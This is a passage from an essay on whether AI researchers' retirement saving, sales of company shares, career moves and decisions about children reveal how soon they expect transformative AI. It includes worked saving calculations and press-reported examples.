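Unlike the Adventists, the followers could have taken the earlier payment out of loyalty, because choosing the later one meant planning for a day that their faith said they would not see. Augenblick and colleagues allow for something like this by treating faith as a "demand for beliefs", an idea they base on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the reward for being right is so large. If people hold a belief partly for what it brings them, they should give it up, or at least stop acting on it,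 when it becomes expensive enough. Varying the later payment was a useful test of this. A follower who privately saw a 20 percent chance that the world would go on gave up 95 dollars on average by refusing the later 500. Some people would give up that much to keep faith, but one would expect others to switch as the later payment grew. The followers' choices barely changed, and the simplest explanation is that they sincerely held their belief with near-total certainty.

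The sample was small and consisted of people committed enough to follow Camping. It provides little evidence about how people behave when they have doubts, and people with short AI timelines usually have doubts.

### From a fixed date to a ten-year forecast

Camping's followers and people who know they carry the Huntington's gene were almost certain of a threat to them personally, and both groups clearly changed their behavior. The fear of nuclear war was shared by a whole country and attached to no particular date, and its effect on saving is small or at least very hard to separate from other influences. The Huntington's study suggests that uncertainty matters more than whether the threat is shared, because people who were unsure whether they carried the gene still lived as if they were safe, even though the threat was entirely personal.

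Drastic choices are therefore much better evidence of what people believe than ordinary ones. Giving up 500 dollars for 5 is very hard to explain unless the person believed in the threat. But people can believe in a threat and still carry on as normal, as people with even odds of a fatal disease did.

The offer made to Camping's followers would reveal little about AI researchers' beliefs, because the method depends on the predicted date being near. Suppose a researcher thinks transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, with the same risk each month, and is sure it will kill everyone. The chance that it arrives in the next month is then about 0.6 percent. She should be willing to give up $5 today for anything above $5.03 in a month, and no experiment could distinguish that three-cent premium from the effect of ordinary impatience. With a ten-year delay she would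 ask for at least $10, but so would someone who wants a return of about 7 percent a year.

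## Retirement saving among AI researchers

Some AI researchers say they have stopped saving for retirement because they don't expect to need the money. Others with similar timelines save as before, and a few save more. All of them could be acting sensibly, depending on what they expect transformative AI to bring.

### How much to save with a short timeline

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies global catastrophes, has proposed that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would save in a normal world.

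The 35-year-old engineer pays $500 a month into a pension that she plans to draw at 65. If she thinks transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and the same yearly chance afterwards, the chance that it has still not arrived when she is 65 is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. Under Denkenberger's rule, she should then save $62.50 a month. If she instead thinks that AI research will either succeed within about ten years or stall for generations, she might see only a 60 percent chance of arrival by the time she is 65, in which case she should save $200 a month.

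For retirement saving, the probability that advanced AI arrives late or never matters more than the median estimate. An Australian commenter made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2024, after Google announced Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI showed its video generator Sora. The commenter regretted every dollar paid into a retirement fund, mainly because very late dates now seemed less likely, though their median estimate had moved less.

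The rule is close to what the standard theory of saving recommends. Suppose the engineer takes home $5,000 a month, will live only on her savings in old age, and has log utility. Without AI, she saves $500 and spends $4,500, a ratio of 1 to 9. If the probability that she will need the money is only 12.5 percent, the best ratio is an eighth of that, or 1 to 72, which means saving $68 a month. Denkenberger's own early calculations also gave slightly more than the rule does. People who more strongly dislike being poor should exceed the rule by more. If σ is 2, the ratio falls with the square root of the probability, and she should save $189.

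The rule assumes that nobody needs savings once transformative AI arrives. That is true if AI causes extinction and nearly true if it brings abundance, but not if it displaces workers. Denkenberger makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, though he suspects that learning to change direction quickly would help them even more than saving.

To include displacement, assume that each dollar the engineer has saved would then matter three times as much as in an ordinary retirement, because she would have to live on her savings from middle age. A saved dollar is worth nothing to her after extinction or abundance. Her timeline is the same in both rows of this table, with a 50 percent chance of arrival in each decade:

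| What she expects if transformative AI arrives | Value of a saved dollar, compared with a world without AI | Best monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% extinction, 50% abundance, 10% displacement | 0.39 | $210 |
| 20% extinction, 30% abundance, 50% displacement | 1.44 | $690 |

In the first case she should cut her contributions by more than half, and in the second she should raise them by more than a third. The dividing line is a one-third chance of displacement, whatever timeline she expects. Expecting transformative AI sooner only strengthens whichever effect is larger.

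A researcher who cuts her contributions therefore reveals that she thinks displacement is fairly unlikely, but not how soon she expects transformative AI. Stopping altogether would reveal more, because in this model she should save something for the chance that AI has not arrived by the time she is 65, and should stop only if she is almost certain that it will have arrived and that it won't leave her poor.

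On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He predicted an extreme form of the abundance scenario, in which AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 and everyone would eventually have an income large enough to buy whatever they wanted.

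Musk's advice not to save for retirement is good only if everyone shares in the gains from AI. Business Insider asked seven experts on AI and personal finance about it, and all of them recommended continuing to pay into a pension, partly because the benefits might be unevenly distributed, according to Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?*. Not saving is also the worse mistake, because if the engineer saves and Musk is right, she has lived on 10 percent less than she could have, but if she doesn't save and he is wrong, she reaches old age with no savings. Musk does not face this risk because he is the richest man in the world.

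Some people argue for saving more because investments could grow enormously. One LessWrong commenter would rather turn $1,000 into $1 million by 2040, when there may be much better things to buy, than spend it now. In reply, another user doubted that most readers could invest more than a six- or seven-figure sum before general AI arrives. Such a sum would matter little compared with billionaires' fortunes if democracy failed, and a working democracy would probably limit what capital could buy. Even if investments do grow that much, this doesn't always justify saving more. With log utility and no other income, the engineer should save the same amount whatever return she expects, because a higher return lets each saved dollar buy more but also makes her richer later, when extra spending is worth less to her.

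A short timeline can also be a reason to save money for use in the next few years. Another LessWrong user suggested saving enough to quit a job and work on AI safety for a while, or to pay someone else to do so. An outsider who saw only the growing balance could easily think the saver was planning for a long retirement.

### Pensions for people who never expect to retire

An employer's contribution can make a pension worthwhile even for someone who expects to die young. Many American employers match some of what a worker pays into a 401(k), the standard workplace retirement account. If the employer matches an engineer's contributions dollar for dollar, each $100 she pays in becomes $200. If she later left the job and withdrew the money before she was 59½, she would usually owe a 10 percent penalty and income tax, which she would also have owed on her wages. She would have $180 before income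 tax, compared with $100 if she had taken the money as wages.

She could therefore be sure that everyone will be dead in ten years and still gain by contributing, as long as she can withdraw the money in time to use it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, contributing is better on average if she can withdraw within about eight years, even if the money earns no return. Some employers take back their contributions from people who leave early, which reduces the gain. But an employer contribution of as little as 12 cents per dollar is enough to cover the early-withdrawal penalty.

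In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Jeff Kaufman describes other ways to get at the money. His main example is the Roth 401(k), in which savers pay tax on their contributions but not on the growth. A saver who has left the company, or whose employer allows it, can move the money into an individual account and then withdraw her contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, she can also take out the growth through a series of equal payments. Retirement accounts generally don't count when officials decide whether someone is poor enough for public benefits, which would matter to a worker who lost her job to AI at 45.

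Kaufman wrote for people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect upheaval, but who still save in ordinary accounts. A survey covering only retirement accounts would wrongly count them as having stopped saving.

Paying into a 401(k) with a generous employer contribution is very weak evidence of a long timeline. Forgoing the employer's contribution is better evidence of a short timeline, although many people do so because they are short of cash or never fill in the form. Contributions to British pensions are a better test, since savers normally cannot withdraw the money before age 55, rising to 57 in 2028.

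### Researchers who have stopped

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known case. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said on a podcast, and when asked, he put the chance that humanity would not last ten years at more than 50 percent, as Gioino reported in October 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave The Atlantic a similar reason in 2025, saying he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around.

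Full automation could displace workers, so it is not by itself a reason to stop saving. Hendrycks's reason holds only if he expects the gains to be widely shared or expects to have other money.

Rob Price interviewed several more people for a 2025 Business Insider report, republished in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, at age 28. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could cause human extinction by 2035. He told Price that he had a good deal of money, much of it from company shares, and planned to have less of it each year. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had also stopped saving for retirement, because he found it hard to picture his money sitting in an account until he was 60 when the world would be so different by then.

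Kokotajlo's plan is the most informative of these. Most people in their twenties who don't pay into a pension expect to start later, whereas he intends to spend money he has already saved, which would leave him badly exposed to displacement. But he can abandon the plan in any year his timeline gets longer. Bricken's decision is harder to interpret because Anthropic's staff own so much stock. About 5,300 employees held shares worth a reported $232 billion when the company went public, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average was $44 million each, though early employees probably have far more than recent ones. Most workers can contribute up to about $24,500 of their wages to a 401(k) in 2026. Someone with even $5 million in shares could skip those contributions for life and retire comfortably even if AI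 never transformed the economy.

Price also spoke to an AI safety researcher who goes by Henry. He sees about a 50 percent chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within the next few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety charities and is building a shelter against engineered diseases, which he expects to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food. The shelter is stronger evidence of his beliefs than a skipped pension contribution would be, because it is of little use except in the kind of disaster he fears. It also shows that he thinks his family could survive one. His donations are harder to interpret, since some people with ordinary expectations also give away a large part of their income. Denkenberger recommends that people with short timelines donate most of the money they no longer need to save, arguing that if AI goes well, the things they want to do before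 they die will become cheaper.

In one story from London, an alignment researcher told a fellow party guest in the summer of 2022 that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they doubted they would need it. The guest later recounted this from memory on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a title claiming that nobody at the workplace paid into a pension at all. British employers must enrol most of their workers in a pension, and the standard minimum contribution is 8 percent of a band of earnings, including the employer's share and tax relief. If the colleagues had opted out and given up their employer's money, that would be strong evidence that they expected not to need a pension. Staying at the minimum would be much weaker evidence, because many people who never think about AI also contribute no more than that.

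### How reporters find these cases

Journalists look for people who have done something striking, so they don't write about a researcher who raised her pension contribution from 6 to 7 percent. If only 1 percent of Anthropic's employees had stopped saving, a reporter could still find 53 of them. One person can also be the subject of several articles. On the day Gioino's article appeared, TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) told the same story about Soares from the same podcast.

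Kokotajlo told Price that he knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same. He is well placed to know, but people tend to befriend those who share their views, so his friends may be unusually worried even for AI researchers.

There does not seem to be a survey that asks AI researchers how they save, and the nearest substitutes cover other people. After Musk's remarks, Business Insider asked the readers of a newsletter whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. About 200 replied, and 6 percent said they would let AI take care of the future, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. The true figure is probably lower, because readers chose whether to answer and gave up nothing by saying yes. Still, the result suggests that a few people in almost any group will say they have given up on saving for retirement.

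Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston have surveyed ordinary workers about AI and their saving plans. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports that in December 2025, about 10 percent feared losing their own job to AI, while 60 percent expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. If AI researchers also worry less about their own jobs than about their industry, even those who predict mass displacement may not save for it.

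### Why a researcher might skip a pension anyway

AI researchers differ from the average worker in several ways that affect saving. Many are young, and people in their twenties often save little because they expect to earn more later. Those at the big companies are paid so well that they don't need a pension, while those at small charities may not be able to afford one. Some campaign publicly against AI development, and an opponent could accuse them of hypocrisy if they were saving for 2055. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so his decision not to save also supports his message. Because he gives up some financial security, the decision is more convincing than the book's title alone, but it also brings him attention.

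Some people who might otherwise stop saving continue for other reasons. Employers often enrol workers automatically, so contributions can continue for years without anyone making a decision. If a researcher's husband thinks her forecast is absurd, their joint savings reflect his timeline as well as hers. One LessWrong user expected superintelligence to make retirement savings pointless in several scenarios but planned to keep saving, mainly to keep "a sense of normalcy". Stopping would have made that person's life feel stranger without much benefit.

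### Researchers and others who keep saving

Several people who read the London story replied that they still paid into their pensions. One joked that anyone working to prevent a global catastrophe could think of the pension as a performance bonus. In another discussion on the same forum, a commenter said their timeline had shortened by about 20 years within a few months, which felt like receiving a terminal diagnosis. The commenter moved into AI work and began donating only to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction, but was still saving for retirement while spending more freely on quality of life.

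This is roughly how someone following Denkenberger's rule would behave, since the rule recommends saving less rather than nothing. An observer who asked only whether the commenter was still saving would miss the change. A drop in contributions from $500 to $210 a month would be better evidence of belief than the fact that someone contributes, but people rarely publish such numbers.

In November 2026, Annapurna asked LessWrong's readers whether shorter timelines had led them to stop saving. The first two users to reply argued against stopping. One said that if the world is heading towards a permanent underclass, people should try to stay out of it, and that rushing through a bucket list makes sense only if AI will take some of those opportunities away. The other was trying to be more careful with money to get through strange times. Both expected upheaval and saw it as a reason to save, which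 makes sense if AI displaces workers.

Price found the same reasoning outside AI research. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, sees the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children, because he expects people's positions in society to become fixed. A student on the Effective Altruism Forum planned to buy AI shares with any spare money as protection against automation.

Scepticism about AI can also go with higher saving. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, distrusts grand predictions and thinks people in the Bay Area reinforce one another's extreme views, but he told Price that he had started to save more because of uncertainty about AI. An observer would see savings rise for both Thorstad, who doubts a rapid transformation, and Choudery, who expects one.

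### A decade without contributions

Soares told the podcast's host that he hadn't paid into his Google 401(k) for ten years. He left Google in 2014 to join the institute he now runs, and American workers generally can't contribute to a former employer's 401(k), so he would have stopped paying into that account whatever he believed about AI. He also hasn't started saving for retirement anywhere else, which is more informative about his beliefs.

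He could not have withdrawn the money without penalty until he was 59½, so his decision in 2016 depended on the chance of reaching that age and needing it. Under Denkenberger's rule, someone aged 30 in 2016, with about thirty years to wait, would save less than 5 percent of the normal amount only if the chance of reaching 60 without transformative AI was below 5 percent. If the risk was the same every year, that implies a 63 percent chance of arrival by 2026, but if it was concentrated in the 2030s and 2040s, the chance by 2026 could have been 10 percent or less. Ten years without contributions are consistent with either timeline, so they don't show that he expected the world to end by about now, or whether events have proved his forecast wrong.

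They also don't show whether his timeline has changed. His saving was the same in 2016 as in 2026, and someone who has already stopped contributing can't contribute less if his timeline gets shorter.

Gioino reports that Soares still has his retirement account from Google. A person who was certain of extinction within a few years could empty the account, pay the penalty and spend the rest. If the chance of extinction is 50% per decade, someone who must wait twenty years for the money has a 25% chance of living to spend it. Soares may have left the money there because he sees a real chance of surviving, because the sum is too small to bother with, or because he has no use for more money now.

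Rising share prices have made not saving for retirement expensive for anyone who does live to retire. The S&P 500 index stood at about 7,787 in mid-August 2026, when *OpenAI Just Hit a $40 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) was published, compared with roughly 2,190 ten years earlier. Someone who had put $10,000 into a fund tracking the index every August from 2016 to 2025 would have had about $224,000, before dividends and fees. Someone who spent the money instead had $100,000 of extra consumption and gave up an account worth more than twice that. We won't know for decades whether this was a mistake, because the money would have been for old age. The loss is smaller if the person saved the money somewhere else, or gave it to a cause that could use it better in 2016 than later.

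### Selling shares in AI companies

Shares matter far more than pensions to employees of the leading AI companies, who have had several chances to sell them. Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic made an estimated $14 billion from private sales over five years, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI held at least eight such sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion.

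In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, and the other 525 sold an average of $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could sell. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of its shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026).

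The October sellers missed a 70 percent rise in OpenAI's value within a year. If they expected OpenAI to transform the economy and keep much of the profit, they may have had reason to keep their shares.

Employees who sold shares in their AI company had not necessarily lost faith in it, because most of their wealth was probably in that one company. Imagine an employee with log utility whose $10 million is all in her employer's shares. She thinks the shares are equally likely to triple or to lose 90 percent of their value, so on average she expects them to gain 55 percent. She should still sell about 70 percent of them, or $7 million worth, and keep the money somewhere safe, because losing nearly everything would hurt her more than tripling her wealth would help.

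People sell shares for other reasons too. Wilson notes that employees of private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell them. Someone who fears extinction has a reason to sell and spend the money soon, while someone who fears displacement may want to keep AI shares as insurance, as in Chen's model. A large sale is therefore consistent with ordinary prudence, doubts about the company, or a strong belief that human extinction is near.

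Anthropic's employees had a similar choice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that some of them would be able to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. By November, the company was worth more than four times as much, but each existing share had gained less than that because the company had issued many new ones.

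When Anthropic went public, its seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares, roughly 1.4 percent of each founder's stake, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each kept about 237 million shares, worth some $19 billion. They had little reason to keep their shares to retain control, since a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder decisions, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 七名联合创始人拟在 IPO 中各套现 2.5 亿美元*.

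The sales look tiny, but the founders were not free to sell everything and must wait about 180 days before they can sell another 29 percent. Even $280 million is more than most people could spend on themselves in a lifetime, so what the founders do with the rest has almost nothing to do with saving for old age. They have also promised to give away most of their wealth (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so when they sell depends partly on when they think charities can best use the money. A founder who expected transformative AI within three years might sell quickly to fund safety research, or hold on in the hope of having ten times as much to give.

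Ordinary employees' sales would be a better test, because these employees could sell up to 10 percent of their locked-up shares as soon as trading began. Together with other insiders, they could have sold as many as 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. But Novaknown points out that ordinary employees don't have to report their trades, so outsiders can't tell how many sold. For the OpenAI sales, the public figures don't show how many eligible employees kept their shares or what fraction of their holdings the sellers sold.

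Knowing what the sellers did with the money would be even more useful. An OpenAI researcher who moved $8 million into 30-year government bonds would seem to expect a fairly normal future, or at least one in which she needs a safe income. One who spent it all within five years would be acting more like Kokotajlo.

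## Career and family decisions of AI researchers

A career or a child commits a person for longer than a pension contribution does, so these choices might reveal more about AI researchers' timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years has reason to cut long training short, choose work that produces results soon, move to where AI research is concentrated and work longer hours now. They may also hesitate to have a child who would be in primary school when transformative AI arrives. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have made such choices because of AI, so the evidence comes from people who have publicly described their own decisions.

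### Leaving education early

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left without a degree. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said in an interview quoted in Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. A four-year degree would have ended in 2027, so her fear, taken literally, implies a very short timeline. But she had also hoped to meet people who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. A student with a thirty-year timeline might also leave a disappointing university to work in a field she cared about.

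In Landymore's article, Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, gave a reason for leaving college other than fear of extinction. If AI will soon automate your career, each year at college makes that career a year shorter. He thought full automation of the economy might be five or six years away. If so, a student with two years of her degree left would spend about a third of her remaining working life finishing it.

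Ordinary worries about work can lead to the same decision as short AI timelines. In *How do I plan my life*, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 considered dropping out or changing subject. The student cited forecasts of general AI by about 2030, but also feared that existing AI had already made jobs for computer science graduates much harder to get. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* also mentions short timelines, alongside objections that would apply in any decade, such as that doctoral students may see their supervisor only once a week and that employers in machine learning care more about good work than degrees.

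How much should a short timeline discourage someone from doing a PhD? Suppose it would take the first six years of a 40-year career, that the student would achieve nothing useful until she finished, and that her work would stop mattering once transformative AI arrived. To be worthwhile, the PhD would have to make each later year of work more valuable by at least this much:

| Chance of transformative AI, with the same risk every year | Improvement needed |
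|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 50% within 20 years | 33% |
| 50% within ten years | 57% |
| 50% within five years | 131% |

One commenter on LessWrong thought a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research, enough to justify the degree even in the table's last row. The table also makes the degree look worse than it is, because doctoral students do real research, some of it on AI safety. A careers adviser who made a similar calculation in 2023 concluded that how well a PhD suits a person should matter more than the forecast. A reader objected that fewer people should start PhDs as timelines shorten. Both can be right, because a shorter timeline should put off only people for whom the degree was barely worthwhile.

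Some people plan for a later date than they expect. If transformative AI arrives in two years, a new student can do almost nothing about it, so she may train for futures in which she would have time to help. A forum user reported often hearing this reasoning from aspiring safety researchers. Such a student might start a PhD whether she gave those later futures a 30 or a 70 percent chance.

### Moving city and working harder

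A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum spent two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child lived in Boston. The commenter wrote that if they still held their 2019 timeline of 30 years, they would probably be looking to settle in Boston, even if that made them somewhat less productive. This is better evidence than the living arrangement alone, because the commenter says what they would have done with a different forecast. It still relies on their own account of their motives, so it is partly a stated belief.

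Without a researcher's own account of a career move, an observer can easily misjudge the reason for it. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher describes leaving the UK's AI Security Institute to move back to the Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research. The stated reason for the move was family, though it looks like someone hurrying to the centre of the field.

Short timelines can lead people to work either more or less. Henry, the safety researcher who is building a shelter, has sworn off dating to concentrate on preventing a catastrophe, according to 不懂经. Jason Liu, an AI consultant interviewed for the same report, said embracing leisure was more or less how he thought about general AI. He was travelling abroad and had taken up jiu-jitsu and ceramics. But he had changed his life after a hand injury stalled his career as a software engineer, so he might have made similar choices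 without AI.

A divorce partly over AI does not necessarily reflect different timelines. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI, said she could not have kept working there if she had stayed with her husband. Both thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether to treat the big AI companies as political enemies. She also said the marriage had many other problems.

### Joining and leaving AI companies

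Joining an AI company is consistent with almost any belief about AI timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI soon may want to influence it before it arrives, or to earn as much as possible before wages fall. Massey Branscomb, an executive at an AI hedge fund, gave the second reason when he warned that people outside the core of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could lose jobs that would never come back. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly may want the salary, the prestige or interesting problems to work on with very large computers. Anthropic's shares have made many of its employees rich, so the prospect of wealth is enough to explain why people apply.

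Moving into safety work, which usually pays less, seems to reveal more about a researcher's timeline, but ordinary motives matter here too. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) attributes a move out of robotics partly to research interests, and adds that a financial safety net made the risk of failure acceptable. An acquaintance of Irpan's had decided to stay in robotics because the economy rewards specialists. The two could have believed in the same timeline and differed only in savings or tolerance for risk.

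Mrinank Sharma finished his PhD before moving to San Francisco to work on AI safety, and resigned from Anthropic two years later. In a letter quoted in Northeast Herald's *Mrinank Sharma AI expert walks away from Anthropic reveals surprising reason*, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there. Someone who knew only his career history could read the finished degree as a sign that he expected a long timeline, the move as a sign that he expected a short one, and the resignation as a sign of either.

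Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 cost him much more. He had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He left two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, considered this proof that he was backing his words with his own money.

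The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but little evidence of how soon he expected transformative AI. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of it within ten years, with the same risk every month, thinks it has only about a 1 percent chance of arriving in the next two months. That person could wait, collect the shares and still have nearly as much time to campaign. Someone who leaves at once probably objects to doing the work at all or wants people to believe them. Coxon gave both reasons. He did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

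He had joined Anthropic earlier that same year because of its reputation for safety. The same fear could therefore explain both why he joined and why he left after seeing how the company worked.

Some of Coxon's colleagues with similar beliefs stayed at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing AI systems, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Their jobs may explain why they stayed and Coxon left better than their timelines do. Coxon was making models more capable. Hubinger and Marks work on controlling them, so they can more easily believe that staying reduces the danger.

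### Arguments about having children

Discussions of AI and parenthood are mostly about whether having a baby would be fair to the child, whether the parents would be happy, and whether a baby would take time from important work.

*Is the AI timeline too short to have children* is a question from someone who had always wanted children and had planned for a long future because that was where their decisions mattered. As the danger seemed to get closer, they began to ask whether their children would suffer and whether they, as the parent, would be to blame. They could not imagine looking at a child without already mourning its death.

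One parent said they had not had a second child because their estimate of the chance of AI arriving by 2040 had risen from 30 percent to more than 70 percent. They thought the decision depended largely on whether someone was working to reduce the danger and whether a baby would interfere with that work. A forum commenter, who may be the same person, had put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely after their AI timeline shortened sharply in 2020, though both parents badly wanted one. These comments are unusually good evidence because the change in plans followed a change in forecast.

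Others would wait to have children. Someone who thinks disaster may be two years away might not want to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant, and if AI turns out well, she may be able to have a child afterwards. A respondent in *Would you have a baby in 2024* had opposed creating new lives since long before the current AI boom, arguing that people should first find out what they can hope for from existence.

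A short timeline can also be a reason to have children sooner. The parent with one child pointed out that caring for a baby is hardest at first and more rewarding later, so people who want children should start early enough to reach the more rewarding years. Older children also need less attention, which would help if rapid changes in AI took up a lot of their parents' time.

The argument for having children as planned is that the child will have a wonderful life if AI brings abundance, and the decision will have made little difference if AI kills everyone quickly. One respondent called this "basically a freeroll", a bet one can win but not lose. Another objected that parents would feel far more anguish if they expected their child to die too, and that dying might matter to the child.

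One reply to a questioner worried about having children compared AI to the centuries when people had children even though half of them died before adulthood. Someone else pointed out that smallpox might kill one child and spare the others, but AI would kill them all together. A parent who could bear the risk of losing one child might not accept the risk of losing all of them at once.

The best-known essay on the subject is Julia Wise's *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). Wise, a mother of three, thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life and die young than never to be born. She argues that most children seem to enjoy life from about the age of one, so even five or ten years would be well worth having. She admits that this assumes the worst outcome is death, and that she has not properly thought through the possibility of a world of torture or misery.

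Her children go to an ordinary school. She compares today's parents to those who prepared their children to be blacksmiths in 1750, when factories were coming but would take decades to replace the old trades. She doesn't want to prepare her children for a strange future, turn out to be wrong, and leave them unready for a normal one. She has made smaller changes, such as travelling more even when the children miss school, which she describes as "more grasshopper, less ant."

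One reader of *Raising children on the eve of AI* questioned whether its argument could safely assume that the children would have reasonably happy lives. Wise quotes C. S. Lewis, who in 1948 urged people to carry on with ordinary life despite the atomic bomb, and this reader wondered what survivors of the bombs and their children would say about that advice. Another reader thought that giving birth is always unfair to the child, because everyone dies eventually. That objection does not depend on AI timelines.

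### Why a birth reveals little about timelines

A new parent may not expect a short life to be a bad one. One woman had assumed a child would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years, because she would be less happy and the child would gain little until later. A month after the birth, she felt having the child would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was pregnant with her second child when she described this.

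Concern for their own happiness would deter parents from having a child only if they expected transformative AI extremely soon. Suppose each of the first three years with a child reduces a mother's happiness by as much as each later year adds, and that nothing counts after transformative AI arrives. If the risk of arrival is the same every year, she gains on average unless she sees more than a 50 percent chance of arrival within three years. If the early years are twice as hard, she gains unless she sees more than a 50 percent chance within about five years. In both cases, a woman who wants a child and sees an even chance of arrival within ten years would still gain on average from having one.

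A researcher may care a lot about the futures in which AI goes well. One father did not expect his daughter ever to have a job, but he thought she would have a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures he could imagine, partly because she would not have a job. His decision to become a parent is compatible with a short timeline unless he considers extinction almost certain.

Some people who think extinction is very likely still have children. A parent-to-be who had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described their circle as "approximately the doomiest of doom-forecasters" and gave the coming baby as an example of acting on their stated views. Unless the parent was wrong about their own beliefs, the decision to have a child was not a sign of hidden optimism in this case.

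Many parents don't consult a forecast. One person who had seen the debate about having children dozens of times thought that "you're gonna do what you want to do and rationalize it", and that biological drives prevail nine times out of ten. Childlessness is just as hard to interpret, because birth rates have fallen below 1.5 children per woman in many rich countries for reasons that have little to do with AI.

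A single choice can be a misleading sign of what someone believes about AI timelines. Aella, a sex researcher in the Bay Area who fears that AI will kill everyone, is gradually spending her savings, which suggests a short timeline. She is also freezing large numbers of her eggs, which seems to suggest a long one, but she told Price she was doing it mostly for fun.

A decision to have children may also predate a parent's current view of AI. The parent of a seven-year-old in 2026 decided to have that child in about 2018, years before ChatGPT, and cannot reverse the decision after changing their mind about AI. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder coming across warnings of extinction while walking home from her children's elementary school. She already had children, so we cannot infer from her having them how she judged those warnings. Only decisions made after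 a person came to believe in a short timeline can test that belief.

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether their timelines have affected their family plans. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, but that concerns policy rather than their own lives.

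The closest comparison is with climate change. Mother Jones' *Climate Scientists Ponder* (2024) covers a survey of scientists who had worked on the UN climate panel's reports, some of whom wondered whether to have a child. It also describes broader research, which has found little consistency between age groups or countries. A study of Americans aged 27 to 45 found that they worried more about how their children would fare in a warmer world than about the children's carbon emissions. In focus groups in Sweden, few people had changed their plans out of fear, or expected to. If AI is similar, many researchers could be frightened without having fewer children. AI may differ, though, because climate change usually threatens a worse life rather than everyone's death within a decade.

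### The charge of hypocrisy

People who predict disaster but still have babies, take holidays and go to work can be accused of not believing what they say. A reader raised this objection with Ozy in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, which introduces interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. To the reader, the changes the interviewees had made to their lives seemed mundane compared with the end of the world, and many interviewees were under social pressure to say that timelines were short.

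The same reader suggested several defences: few people behave strangely when nobody around them does, drastic changes could turn out badly if the forecast is wrong, and holidays and childcare may be the best way to spend a short life.

The last two defences are convincing. The first is less so, because if social pressure can make believers act normally, it can also make doubters repeat their friends' forecasts. Small changes, such as Wise's extra trips with her children, are a fairer test of belief than drastic ones, because people lose little by making them if the forecast is wrong. If someone expects the world to last only five years but won't bring forward a holiday she badly wants, that is harder to explain than her not making a drastic change.

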